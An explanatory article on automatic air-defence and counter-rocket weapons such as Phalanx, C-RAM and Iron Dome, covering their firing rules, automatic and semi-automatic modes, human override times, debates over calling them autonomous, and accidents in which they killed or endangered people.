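# Automatic air-defence and counter-rocket weapons: fixed firing rules, human override and the record of deaths

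## How these weapons decide to fire, and what people still decide

Automatic air-defence weapons are guns and missile launchers that can detect an incoming missile, rocket or aircraft, choose it as a target and fire at it without a further human order. Navies mount them on warships, and armies place them around bases, airfields and towns. Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT invented the first, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Radars and computers have improved greatly since then, but the operating principle is the same.

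Armed forces let a computer fire these weapons because a crew has so little time to respond. A missile flying at 280 metres per second covers its last five kilometres in about 18 seconds, during which a crew would have to notice it, identify it, aim and fire. Engineers therefore write the firing rules in advance, and people keep a few decisions, including whether to stop the weapon. It matters how strictly the rules limit what the weapon fires at, and whether anyone can stop it in time, because some of these weapons have killed people they were never meant to hit.

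### From radar echo to shot

The sequence is much the same in every system. A radar sends out radio signals and picks up the echoes from objects in the air. The computer joins successive echoes from one object into a *track*, a record of its position, speed, course and assigned identity. The next step, *classification*, labels the track as, for example, a ballistic missile, an aircraft or an unknown. According to SIPRI, most systems base this label only on the object's trajectory and velocity.

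Two further checks help prevent fire on the wrong aircraft. Crews enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, and the computer uses them to mark zones where it is safe to shoot. Many missile systems also carry *identification friend or foe* (IFF), which sends a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer to identify themselves. A missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed. IFF is also uncommon on *close-in weapon systems*, the short-range guns and missiles that form the last defence against a missile about to hit.

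When several tracks qualify as targets at once, the computer ranks them. A close-in weapon generally engages the most imminent threat first. A longer-range system such as Iron Dome, Israel's rocket interceptor, calculates where each rocket will land and whether it warrants an interceptor. The Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage 36 of them at once.

After the weapon fires, the system checks the result of the shot. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how air defences have changed the operator's job, lists this assessment as the system's last function. If the target is still coming, the weapon can fire again. An *engagement* lasts from the decision to shoot until the shot hits, misses or is aborted.

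### A fixed rule at work

A fixed firing rule is an if–then statement. In SIPRI's simplest example, a landmine detonates if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms. An air-defence rule has more conditions, all of which must hold at once. For example, a ship's gun might fire only if, among other conditions, an object is heading towards the ship. This can be tested by calculating how close the object will pass if it holds its course. That distance is *r* sin *θ*, where *r* is the object's distance from the ship and *θ* is the angle between its course and the straight line to the ship.

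| Fire only if | Track A, a missile | Track B, an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is above 200 m/s | 280 m/s: yes | 230 m/s: yes |
| Predicted path passes within 100 m of the ship | 4,800 × sin 0.2° ≈ 17 m: yes | 4,000 × sin 30° = 2,000 m: no |
| Range is below 5 km | 4.8 km: yes | 4 km: yes |
| No friendly reply | Silent: yes | Silent: yes |
| Inside the permitted zone | Inside: yes | Inside: yes |
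| Result | Fire | Hold |

Track B fails only one condition, but that is enough to stop the gun from firing at it. If the pilot turned 30 degrees towards the ship, the airliner would meet every condition. The rule uses five measurements, none of which identifies an airliner, and the same measurements always give the same answer. This makes the gun's behaviour easy to test beforehand, and a helicopter at 60 metres per second is safe from it on any course. It also means that an airliner's protection depends on somebody having drawn the zone properly.

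The computer of the Phalanx, an American ship's gun, works out whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship and whether its speed falls within a set range. Crews can adjust the limits of that range by hand. The rule is "fixed" in the sense that it does not change itself during an engagement, though people can change it between engagements.

### Two modes

In *automatic mode* the weapon fires at any target that meets its programmed criteria unless a person stops it. The person watching is usually called a *human on the loop*. In *semi-automatic mode* the computer finds and tracks targets, but a person, the *human in the loop*, must authorise each shot. Many weapons offer both modes.

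It is hard for outsiders to learn which mode a crew uses on a given day. The mode depends on the *rules of engagement*, the orders stating when and on whose authority a crew may fire, which change with the situation. SIPRI found too little information to compare systems in detail, but assumed that close-in weapons normally run with a human on the loop because they are the last line of defence. For larger missile systems such as the American Patriot, the choice depends on the threat and the circumstances. On ships with Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, full automatic mode is for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

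Official statements can also be unclear about what people decide. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for Britain's Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that even defensive systems such as Phalanx needed a human to "authorise weapons release". That is true of semi-automatic mode, and it could also be true of automatic mode if switching the mode on counts as the authorisation.

Writers use the labels differently. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, put a human in the loop wherever the machine stops and waits for a person, and SIPRI does the same. Bode and Watts reserve "in the loop" for people who deliberate about a target or pick one from a list. If the program selects the target and a person merely approves it, they count that person as on the loop, because approval under time pressure can shrink into a brief chance to object. They have a point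 about practice, but the other usage is more helpful for describing the weapon because it tells you what happens if nobody does anything. The weapon fires if a human is on the loop, but not if a human is in the loop.

### The decisions that people keep

Even in automatic mode, people make three decisions about the weapon. The first two times in the table are approximate and vary a good deal.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | How long before a shot |
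|---|---|---|
| Placing the weapon | Military planners and the local commander; at sea, whoever sets the ship's course | Hours to months |
| Switching on automatic mode | The commander on the spot, under the rules of engagement | Minutes to days |
| Overriding it | The operator at the console, or a commander giving a hold-fire order | Seconds |

Much of the protection against wrongful firing comes from where the weapon is placed. Few fast objects other than missiles fly straight at a warship in open water, but the same gun beside a busy airport would meet them every few minutes. The permitted targets also vary with location. The land-based version of Phalanx engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship's version can also fire on fast attack boats. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the higher risk of wrongful engagements and collateral damage on land.

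A commander who switches on automatic mode assumes that the surroundings will stay roughly as they are. The longer the mode stays on, the less reliable that assumption becomes, since aircraft may arrive that nobody expected when the commander made the decision. Bode and Watts raise this worry, and also ask how many targets a weapon may engage before a person next steps in.

An *override* is a person stopping an engagement that the machine has begun or is about to begin. For five of the close-in weapons that Bode and Watts examined, the reported time from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode is around six seconds, during which a missile at 280 metres per second travels about 1.7 kilometres. An operator has to see the track, doubt it and act within that time. Scharre and Horowitz, who are fairly relaxed about these weapons, concede that a supervisor may be too late to prevent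 a wrong engagement, but say the supervisor can stop the weapon from continuing, and that the crew sits close enough to shut it down physically if the software fails. So an override is better at limiting the number of wrong shots than at preventing the first one. To prevent the first, the operator generally has to anticipate the problem, such as an aircraft drifting towards the zone where the weapon may fire, and order the weapon to hold fire before the aircraft meets the firing rule.

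### Automatic or autonomous?

Writers who agree on every fact above still disagree about whether to call these weapons "autonomous", and much of the disagreement comes from using the word for different things. Scharre and Horowitz separate three: the relation between person and machine, the machine's complexity, and the kind of task it performs. A toaster and a landmine are both very simple, and both work without human help once someone has set them going, but people worry about the landmine because of the task it performs.

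If autonomy concerns the relation between person and machine, the invented ship's gun is autonomous in automatic mode. The United States takes this view, and the Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) found this definition nearly unchanged from the Pentagon's previous directive. The 2023 version drops "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise looks at whether a weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention.

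If autonomy depends on complexity, the same gun is far from autonomous. A British definition, which the Ministry of Defence used in 2011 and again in 2017, reserved the word for a system that can understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action from it. A gun that checks five numbers does not understand intent, so under this definition it is automated, meaning that anyone who knows its rules can predict its output. A House of Lords committee urged the government to bring the definition into line with those of other countries, and critics complained that no foreseeable weapon would meet it.

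Roboticists draw the line between automated and autonomous machines differently. Alan Winfield, whom Bode and Watts quote, calls a machine automated if it runs through a fixed sequence of actions, and autonomous if its sensors determine what it does next. By that test, both a robot vacuum cleaner and the gun are autonomous. Bode and Watts adopt a version of this distinction but admit that it is not always easy to uphold.

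A government that calls its weapon "highly automated" rather than "autonomous" suggests that people have more control over it, and may keep it out of a future treaty. Manufacturers have an incentive to call the same weapon autonomous when they are selling it. Scholars also use the terms inconsistently. Scharre and Horowitz argue that autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet, so a definition that covers many existing weapons must be wrong. In the same paper, they call Aegis and Patriot "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems".

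The United Nations talks have moved towards a broader definition of an autonomous weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, defines such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a human operator set the target's parameters. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's September 2026 session, the chair explained that the wording depended on what a system can do, and that the group had not adopted proposals based on its purpose. Calling a gun defensive would therefore not exempt it, although the 2025 draft leaves room to exclude certain types of system later. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), countries agreed in November 2026 to spend two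 years developing an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

None of this changes what the gun does. "Automatic" is the safer word for a firing mode because it means the machine fires by itself, without implying how intelligent it is.

### How many there are

SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air-defence systems, 63 of which had deployed more than one type. Not all 89 necessarily have weapons that can fire on their own, because SIPRI's map of the same countries groups "automatic" and "semi-automatic" systems together, and some of these may always require a person to authorise the shot. In a narrower count from 2015, Scharre and Horowitz found at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defences with a human-supervised automatic mode, including devices that protect tanks from rockets. That figure is probably too low now.

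Bode and Watts made the closest public study of these modes, examining 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 close-in weapons, 11 systems that defend a wider area and 6 that intercept ballistic missiles. They found that modern versions of the older close-in weapons, such as Phalanx and the Russian AK-630M, can run in manual mode (their name for semi-automatic) or automatic mode. Patriot also has an automatic mode, and the Israeli Arrow can use one in certain circumstances. People involved in designing an Indian missile-defence system said that it might need a human only to abort an interception.

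The evidence in the individual entries of Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021) is uneven. The entry for Goalkeeper, a Dutch ship's gun, includes the manufacturer's statement that it performs the whole process automatically, from surveillance to destruction, and a reaction time of 5 to 6 seconds. The entry for the AK-630M gives no reaction time. Watts and Bode conclude that the operator of the French Crotale missile system has only a time-limited veto, but the passage they quote is about overriding the computer's choice of sensor, not stopping a shot. Iron Dome, which the study counts among the 28, is missing from the catalogue's list of contents.

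Much of the material comes from sales brochures and the trade press, and Bode and Watts ask readers to treat it as indicative. It is decent evidence that automatic modes are common but not of how often crews use them, because the rules of engagement may forbid a mode that a weapon has.

### Three meanings of "lethal"

People who call these weapons lethal may mean any of three things, and the record of deaths makes no sense until they are apart.

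Some armed sentry guns can select people as targets, such as South Korea's Super aEgis II, which SIPRI classes as an anti-personnel weapon. The ICRC most wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that are unpredictable; for other autonomous weapons, A News reports, it asks for restrictions. Air defences mostly do not select people as targets, but there are exceptions. The Russian state exporter advertises an upgraded AK-630M for use against exposed enemy troops on the shore. According to Watts and Bode, crews of the original model can direct such fire from an optical control post, so a person may well be aiming.

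A weapon that fires at objects may also kill people. Scharre and Horowitz stress that automatic defences target missiles, rockets and aircraft, never people. That correctly describes the firing rule, but aircraft usually have people in them. The rule in the table doesn't mention people, yet it would have killed everyone aboard Track B after the turn. *Friendly fire*, which hits one's own or allied forces by mistake, often happens this way, as it did when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003. Bullets that miss their target may also hit people where they land.

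Finally, a person may order the fatal shot. The computer tracks the target and may mislabel it, but the weapon fires only on a human command. The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner this way in 1988.

The UN draft does little to separate these cases. *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reported that the chair's team had removed a passage defining "lethal". Under the December 2025 version, a system stays in the category even if it can be used without killing anyone, for instance to destroy objects. That may suit a treaty, which has to cover weapons before they kill, but anyone tracing a particular death needs to know what the weapon was aimed at, which mode it was in, and whether a person gave the order.

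## Phalanx: the ship's gun that can fire without an order

In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* off Port Said with Soviet-made Styx missiles, killing 47 of her crew. This was the first time one ship had sunk another with guided missiles, and the boats were much smaller than the *Eilat*. Navies that had planned their defences against aircraft now had to stop missiles, which were smaller and which any minor navy could buy. The American company General Dynamics began designing Phalanx in 1969.

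Missile designers soon made the problem worse by making their weapons fly low. The Military.com article *The Only Missile Attack on the Modern US Navy* describes the French Exocet as skimming the sea at about two metres and just under the speed of sound. The curve of the earth hides a missile at that height for most of its flight. A radar antenna 15 metres above the water can detect it at about 22 km at best, and at 300 metres per second the missile arrives 73 seconds later. The ship's longer-range missiles have to stop it in that time, and Phalanx fires at it if they fail.

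The US Navy tested a prototype aboard USS *King* in 1973 and sent it back for more work. An improved version passed its trials on USS *Bigelow* in 1977, and in 1980 the carrier *Coral Sea* became the first ship with a full installation. The navies of 15 other countries have since adopted the gun.

### From search to the next target

A Phalanx mount combines a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, two radars and a computer. It needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water, so it can keep working after damage that disables the ship's other weapons. The drawback of this independence is that the early versions had no information about their surroundings except what their own radars measured.

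The search radar gives the computer each object's bearing, range, speed, heading and height. In automatic control, the computer ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres, according to *Description for Phalanx* on NavWeaps, a reference site for naval guns.

The computer then checks whether each track is approaching, on course for the ship and within the speed limits. According to the best-known description, which is unofficial, an object heading elsewhere still qualifies if it could turn and hit the ship.

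More aircraft pass the test for turning than would pass a straight-line prediction. The airliner that the invented rule excluded earlier was 4 km away and heading 30 degrees off the line to the ship. To hit the ship, it would have to turn in a circle with a radius of 4,000 / (2 sin 30°) = 4,000 metres, which takes a sideways acceleration of 230² / 4,000 ≈ 13 m/s², or about 1.35 times gravity. Missiles can turn much harder than that, so a program that allows for a missile's turns can't rule out the airliner by its course alone. The speed limits may not rule it out either, because many anti-ship missiles fly at about the speed of an airliner.

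Nor does Phalanx have IFF, so a friendly jet has no way to identify itself to the gun.

When a track passes the tests, the mount swings towards it and the track radar takes over, at about 8 km. This radar covers a much smaller patch of sky far more precisely. The computer waits until the chance of a hit is highest, and then the gun either fires or signals to the operator that it is time to fire. The most common published figure for the missile's distance at that moment is about 2 km, while NavWeaps gives 3,600 metres for one version. Both are consistent with an effective range of about 1,490 metres, because the gun has to fire before the missile comes within that range. The rounds leave the barrel at 1,100 metres per second and need at least 1.35 seconds to cover 1,490 metres. In that time a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers about 400 metres, so to hit it at the edge of effective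 range, the gun has to open fire when the missile is about 1,900 metres away. For a missile flying at 850 metres per second, the distance is about 2,600 metres.

The track radar then follows both the target and the gun's own rounds, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes as a closed loop. If the rounds are passing two metres to the left of a missile 1,000 metres away, the error is two thousandths of a radian, and the computer moves the barrels to the right by that much while the gun is still firing. Phalanx can therefore start firing with a rougher prediction than older guns needed and correct it dozens of rounds later.

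The computer also decides when to stop firing. NavWeaps reports that an early upgrade matched the length of the burst to the type of target, which saved ammunition for the next one. General Dynamics' brochure *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024) lists a magazine of 1,550 rounds and firing rates of 3,000 or 4,500 a minute, so at the higher rate the gun empties its magazine in about 21 seconds. Once the computer assesses a target as destroyed, the mount turns to the next threat. That assessment also comes from radar, and wreckage that keeps flying towards the ship can pass the same tests as an intact missile.

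### What the crew can set

The crew can raise the minimum target speed, within limits set by the system, so that the gun does not fire at helicopters and light aircraft, but then it will not fire at slow drones either.

The more important setting is the mode, and Navy training manuals list two main ones, automatic and manual. "Manual" here means semi-automatic, with the operator firing after the computer shows a "recommend fire" signal. The operator sits at a panel near the mount or at one in the combat information centre, where the crew follows the radar picture. In automatic mode, the operator can break off an engagement with a manual override.

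The navy keeps a person in the loop when Phalanx is used against small boats. The Block 1B version, which dates from 1999, added an infrared camera that lets an operator see and select slow or floating targets. Missiles arrive too fast for that, so the search-to-kill sequence for them stayed automatic.

A warship often has its own helicopter in the air and friendly aircraft and ships nearby, and automatic fire could hit any that come within the gun's reach. If the captain expects no attack, the gun can stay in standby, where it engages nothing. If missiles may already be in the air, the captain has reason to switch automatic fire on, because waiting for a person to approve each shot can lead to the loss of the ship.

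### Five seconds

The effect of waiting for an operator's approval can be calculated from two published figures, an effective range of about 1,490 metres and a firing rate of 75 rounds a second. A missile flying at *v* metres a second crosses that range in 1,490 / *v* seconds. The table covers one missile flying just below the speed of sound and another at about two and a half times the speed of sound. Its middle rows assume that an operator must approve the shot and does so one or two seconds after the gun would otherwise have fired.

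| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 1,490 m to the ship | 5.0 s | 1.8 s |
| Rounds the gun can fire in that time | about 370 | about 130 |
| Rounds left if approval comes 1 s late | about 300 | about 55 |
| Rounds left if approval comes 2 s late | about 220 | none |
| Time between the track radar taking over at 8 km and the missile reaching 1,490 m | 22 s | 7.7 s |

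Opening fire early to allow for the rounds' flight time adds about a second to these times, but it also means the operator has to approve firing sooner. In manual mode, the signal appears when the computer would otherwise have fired, so any hesitation shortens the firing time.

Against the slower missile, a person can approve the shot and still leave the gun a reasonable chance, because the operator has had the track on the screen for about 20 seconds by then and can decide beforehand. They make that decision while watching a symbol move, and have little or no chance to revise it. Against the faster missile, a two-second delay is as bad as not firing. If a second missile followed close behind the first, the operator would not have even the 20 seconds.

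A supervisor who only has to veto firing has more time to act, because the crew most needs to protect friendly aircraft from its own gun, and most of these fly slower than missiles. A jet at 175 metres per second takes 37 seconds to get from 8 km to 1,490 metres, which gives a supervisor who knows it is friendly time to stop the gun. This is a good argument for putting the human on the loop rather than in it, at least on a ship that is expecting missiles. But it holds only if somebody knows whose jet it is, and it doesn't apply to mistakes that happen after the gun has opened fire.

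The Dutch Goalkeeper, from the same years, has similarly little time to react. It has seven barrels, fires heavier 30 mm rounds at 70 a second and carries 1,190 of them. It reportedly takes 5.5 seconds to detect and destroy a sea-skimming missile flying at twice the speed of sound, opening fire at 1,500 metres and finishing at 300. The missile crosses those 1,200 metres in under 1.8 seconds, enough time to fire about 120 rounds. The rest of the 5.5 seconds is spent detecting and tracking the missile and aiming the gun. Unlike Phalanx, Goalkeeper has IFF. General Dynamics advertises Phalanx as the only such gun in service that performs the whole sequence autonomously, but the maker of Goalkeeper claims the same for its gun.

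Phalanx has to destroy a missile well short of the ship because the wreckage keeps moving. On 10 February 1983, during weapons training, a target drone skipped off the sea and struck the frigate USS *Antrim*, starting fires and killing a civilian instructor, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's ship history, *Antrim II (FFG-20)*. Popular lists of Phalanx accidents include this death and attribute it to the gun having just hit the drone at close range, but the official history does not mention the gun. Even if the popular version is right, the gun hit its intended target and the wreckage killed the instructor.

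### *El Paso* and *Iwo Jima*, 1989

The clearest case of Phalanx rounds killing someone came in an exercise off the coast of Virginia. The amphibious cargo ship USS *El Paso* was firing at a target drone when rounds from her Phalanx hit the bridge of USS *Iwo Jima*, an amphibious assault ship. They killed *Iwo Jima*'s navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, aged 32, and injured a sailor. The *Naval Vessel Historical Evaluation* (2019) of *El Paso* confirms the source of the rounds and the casualties. NAVSEA, the command responsible for the navy's ships, drew it up before disposing of *El Paso*. The navy said the death happened on the Wednesday, which was 11 October. Many later accounts give the date as 13 October, but newspapers were already reporting the death by then.

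The usual explanation is that the gun hit the drone, then fired on it again as a continuing threat while it fell towards the sea, with *Iwo Jima* beyond it in the line of fire. This fits the firing tests, because a drone with a dead engine keeps closing on the ship at nearly its old speed until it hits the water, and so stays within the speed limits. But the navy's first statement mentioned only unidentified objects from *El Paso*'s Phalanx, and NAVSEA gives neither the mode nor the reason for the second burst. The death is confirmed, and automatic fire is the likely cause, but the evidence for that cause is much weaker than people usually suggest when they repeat the story.

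If the gun did re-engage by itself, an operator would have had to override it almost at once. Phalanx fired 50 rounds a second at the time, so it would have fired another 100 while an operator took two seconds to see what was wrong.

The death is also easy to miss in official records. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Navy Surface Ship Accidents Since World War II* lists fatal accidents and lost ships, including other accidents that killed one person. It omits both the *Iwo Jima* officer and the *Antrim* instructor, so a count of Phalanx deaths based on it would be zero.

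### *Jarrett* and *Missouri*, 1991

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi shore battery fired two Silkworm missiles at a group of ships that included the American battleship *Missouri*, the frigate USS *Jarrett* and the British destroyer *Gloucester*. *Missouri* launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse a missile's radar. According to the Pentagon's review of friendly fire in the war, *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, which was in "automatic target-acquisition mode", fixed on the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit *Missouri*. The review records no injuries, though some later accounts say one sailor had a slight shrapnel wound. *Gloucester* shot down an incoming missile with Sea Dart missiles, so Phalanx played no part in saving the battleship.

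Some people have doubted that the chaff set the gun off, because a chaff cloud soon slows to the speed of the wind, a small fraction of a missile's speed, and the minimum-speed test ought to reject it. One rival theory is that an operator on *Jarrett* fired by hand, but no evidence for that has come to light. The official phrase is also ambiguous, since a gun can acquire a target automatically and still wait for a person to fire. *Jarrett*'s gun probably fired automatically at a false target.

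Whatever the gun was aiming at, *Missouri*'s position put her in the path of its rounds. She was between 3.7 and 5.6 km from *Jarrett*, more than twice the gun's effective range, but Phalanx rounds can travel about 5.5 km. A round that misses keeps going until it hits something or falls into the sea. The land version of the gun therefore fires shells that destroy themselves, while the ship's version fires solid metal penetrators.

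The published tests that Phalanx applies before firing limit what it aims at, but none concerns what lies behind the target. In 1989 and 1991, its rounds hit ships it was not aiming at. Someone has to keep friendly ships out of the line of fire beforehand, by arranging the formation or switching the gun off. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx could not have done this by itself. NavWeaps notes that no early version was connected to a ship self-defence system, so the gun had no information about the fleet around it.

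### *Yugiri* and the Intruder, 1996

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6E Intruder, a two-seat attack aircraft, during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing a target for the ship's two Phalanx guns, and one gun hit the aircraft instead. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, a later reconstruction, puts the jet at 700 feet and 340 knots (about 175 metres per second) in clear weather. Both men ejected, and *Yugiri*'s crew picked them up within minutes. The pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face. He told his wife that the rounds had struck the centre of the plane rather than the cockpit, "and that's why we're alive" (Los Angeles Times, 1996).

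The day after the accident, The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported a Japanese navy official's suggestion that a mechanical problem was the cause. By October, the Japanese inquiry had attributed the accident to errors by the ship's gunnery officer and captain, according to the same newspaper's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

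The inquiry's conclusion makes much better sense with the longer of the two reported lengths for the tow cable. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles (4 km) behind the aircraft, while a Japanese defence official told Reuters that the cable was 100 metres long. If the gun reaches 1,490 metres in each direction, an aircraft flying over the ship is within its reach for 2,980 metres. With 4 km of cable, there would have been a gap of about a kilometre, or six seconds at the jet's speed, between the aircraft leaving the gun's reach and the target entering it, and the gunnery officer could have waited for that gap. With 100 metres of cable, there would have been no gap, and no order to fire would have been safe.

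The accident does not fit neatly under either mode. An officer gave the order to fire, but it is less clear whether that order approved a particular track or released the gun to fire at whatever it found. The intended target was a banner of radar-reflecting material, and the jet was a large metal object ahead of it on the same path. In some accounts the radar locked on to the jet from the start, and in others it picked up the target and followed the cable. Either way, the jet met the firing criteria, and the gun had no IFF to rule it out.

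IFF might have saved the Intruder, but it would not have helped in the other two accidents. Neither a falling drone nor a chaff cloud is a friendly aircraft with a transponder, and the ships that were hit were not the targets. The War Zone considers the cameras later added to Phalanx useful for preventing friendly fire because an operator can look at what the gun is tracking. That is probably true for a slow aircraft on a clear day, if somebody looks before the gun fires.

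A Phalanx can also fire stray rounds because of crew error rather than its firing rules. In May 1994 a gun aboard USS *Lake Erie* fired two rounds over Pearl Harbor during a test of its firing circuit, because sailors had not made the required inspections and had missed the rounds in the ammunition feed. Nobody was hurt.

### With automatic fire off, and with a mile to spare

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, apparently mistaking it for a legitimate target. Both hit within 30 seconds of each other, killing 37 sailors. The United States was not a party to the war and the crew expected no attack. The Phalanx was in standby, and nobody had armed the chaff launchers. Accounts differ on whether the aircraft was a Mirage fighter or, according to Military.com, a converted business jet.

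People often cite *Stark* as a reason to leave automatic fire on, and its 37 deaths weigh heavily against the one officer killed on *Iwo Jima*. The ship's only Phalanx was in standby and could not have stopped the missiles, but automatic mode might not have saved the ship either. The gun was at the stern and could turn only 150 degrees to either side of its centreline, which left a blind arc of 60 degrees towards the bow. The missiles struck the port side near the bridge. If they came from far enough forward, the gun could not have pointed at them until someone noticed them and the captain turned the ship.

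On 30 January 2024, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. It got past every defence with a longer range than the Phalanx and came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely* before her Phalanx shot it down. This was the first time the gun had destroyed a Houthi missile, and there were no injuries or damage. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers a mile in a little over five seconds. The published reports do not give the gun's firing mode, but automatic fire is more likely because so little time was left.

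The US Navy still justifies the gun by how little time there is to respond. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from the navy's Dahlgren weapons centre, describes it as built for responses that "exceed human reaction times". The navy has also put the Phalanx radar on a missile launcher, SeaRAM, which gains some seconds by reaching further than the gun. Dahlgren engineers have been connecting the gun's upgrades to the Aegis combat system so that it can coordinate with the ship's other defences (Kunstmann, 2025). Such a connection could give the gun the position of a friendly ship behind the target, which *Jarrett*'s gun lacked in 1991. The Aegis programme director quoted in the article still values Phalanx as an "independent" defence, since a gun that relies on the rest of the ship may fail along with it.

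## C-RAM and Iron Dome: shooting down rockets over bases and towns

In 2004 the US Army wanted a way to stop the rockets and mortar shells that insurgents kept firing into its bases in Iraq, and the navy's Phalanx gun was the quickest option available. Engineers put the gun on a trailer with its own generator and tested it that November, and the first guns reached Iraq in 2005. The army calls this version the Land-based Phalanx Weapon System. Most people call it C-RAM, for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar, although the name strictly covers the whole network of radars, alarms and guns.

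Unlike a warship in open water, a base has helicopters landing inside the fence, friendly drones and jets overhead, and often a city outside. A gun that fired at every fast incoming object would eventually hit friendly aircraft, and its stray shells would fall on nearby streets.

Crews on land have one advantage, because mortar shells and ordinary rockets cannot steer. Once a radar has measured part of the path, a computer can predict the rest, including where the round will land. It can't do that for an aircraft, whose pilot may turn at any moment. Both C-RAM and Iron Dome therefore use the predicted point of impact as their main test of whether to shoot.

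### How a C-RAM crew decides to fire

Several radars scan for launches. The Lightweight Counter Mortar Radar covers every direction out to about 7.5 km and estimates where a shell came from and where it will land. The U.S. Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) describes a command system that merges the radars' reports into one track and passes it to the guns and the alarms. The network also includes the Sentinel radar, which has the IFF that the ship's gun lacks.

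The alarms normally sound only where the round is likely to land. Hiatt (2010) reports in *Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex* that soldiers looked after more than 200 warning towers at the complex, a large American base in Baghdad. A false alarm puts people on the floor for a minute, while a false shot can send hundreds of shells over a city, so it makes sense to sound the alarm on weaker evidence than a crew would fire on. The alarm also protects people from rounds that the guns cannot reach.

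The manual requires a round's predicted point of impact to be inside a designated protected area before the guns engage it. The gun's radar starts precise tracking only after the system determines that the round threatens that area, so it does not precisely track a shell headed for an empty field.

A person then has to give the order to fire. In Baghdad in 2010, according to Hiatt, soldiers in an engagement centre processed the tracks, and the officer on duty, the battle captain, gave the command if the airspace was clear and the object met the known criteria for a rocket or shell. The computer could have checked the criteria alone, but whether the airspace was clear depended on things the gun's radar could not measure, such as whose helicopter was about to take off. The crew had between three and 30 seconds to do all this. They fired the gun by remote control, and the armed sailor beside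 it was there to guard and repair it.

This is semi-automatic mode with a human in the loop. According to the manual, the gun's radar provides "autonomous target detection and engagement", so the weapon can probably fire without the order, but the army in Baghdad chose to keep that step. A battle captain has three seconds to act, too little time to ask a superior, so general permission to fire must be in place before a rocket is launched. Under the manual, the platoon's leader sits in a command post on the base, where he can settle authorisation with the base commander.

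The crews at the guns decide even less. *Iowa Soldiers make history in U.S. Army air defense mission* (Smith, 2022) describes two-man teams of the Iowa National Guard who spent 12-hour shifts beside their guns in 2021 at Al Asad, an air base in western Iraq. One soldier called himself his gun's babysitter. The warning "Prepare to engage" reached the teams over the radio.

### Where the shells go

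A platoon leader gives each weapon a sector of fire, with a left and a right limit, and the weapon engages targets inside it. According to the manual, this spreads fire across the attackers and keeps two weapons from shooting at the same one. The limits also control where the misses go. If a sector stops short of a landing pad or a crowded district, that direction is in effect blocked. Rockets can then arrive from the blocked side without that gun firing at them, which is one reason to place guns in pairs with overlapping fire, as the manual advises.

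As the other precaution, the land version fires explosive shells instead of the ship's solid penetrators. These shells burst on hitting a target or, if they miss, when their tracer burns out. This greatly reduces the danger to people below, but fragments still fall and fuses sometimes fail. A four-second burst at 75 rounds a second fires 300 shells, so if one fuse in a hundred failed, three live shells would land around the base.

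One gun reportedly defends about 1.3 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of some 640 metres. A large base is much bigger, so commanders have to choose what the guns will cover and rely on alarms elsewhere.

The combat record is long but thinly documented. A spokesman for Raytheon, by then the gun's maker, said in 2008 that the guns had defeated 105 attacks, most of them with mortars, but that count leaves out the rounds that got through. British crews used the weapon at Basra, where Forces News' *Frightening Footage From Phalanx Battery Emerges* shows them firing at incoming mortar rounds. The Iowa soldiers lived through about 40 attacks at Al Asad, and on 5 June 2021 their guns shot down two drones, the first that C-RAM had destroyed outside training. That August, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, C-RAM fired on a rocket aimed at Kabul airport. The army still trains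 with the gun, and CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Video Gallery* includes a live-fire exercise from August 2025.

Neither Hiatt nor Smith mentions anyone hurt by the gun's own shells, but both wrote for the military's news services, and the people most at risk lived outside the base.

### Mantis: automatic once switched on

Germany ordered its own version of this defence, called Mantis, in 2009 to protect its camps in Afghanistan. Mantis has up to six 35 mm guns, two sensor units and one command post. Each shell releases 152 small tungsten projectiles, like a shotgun cartridge.

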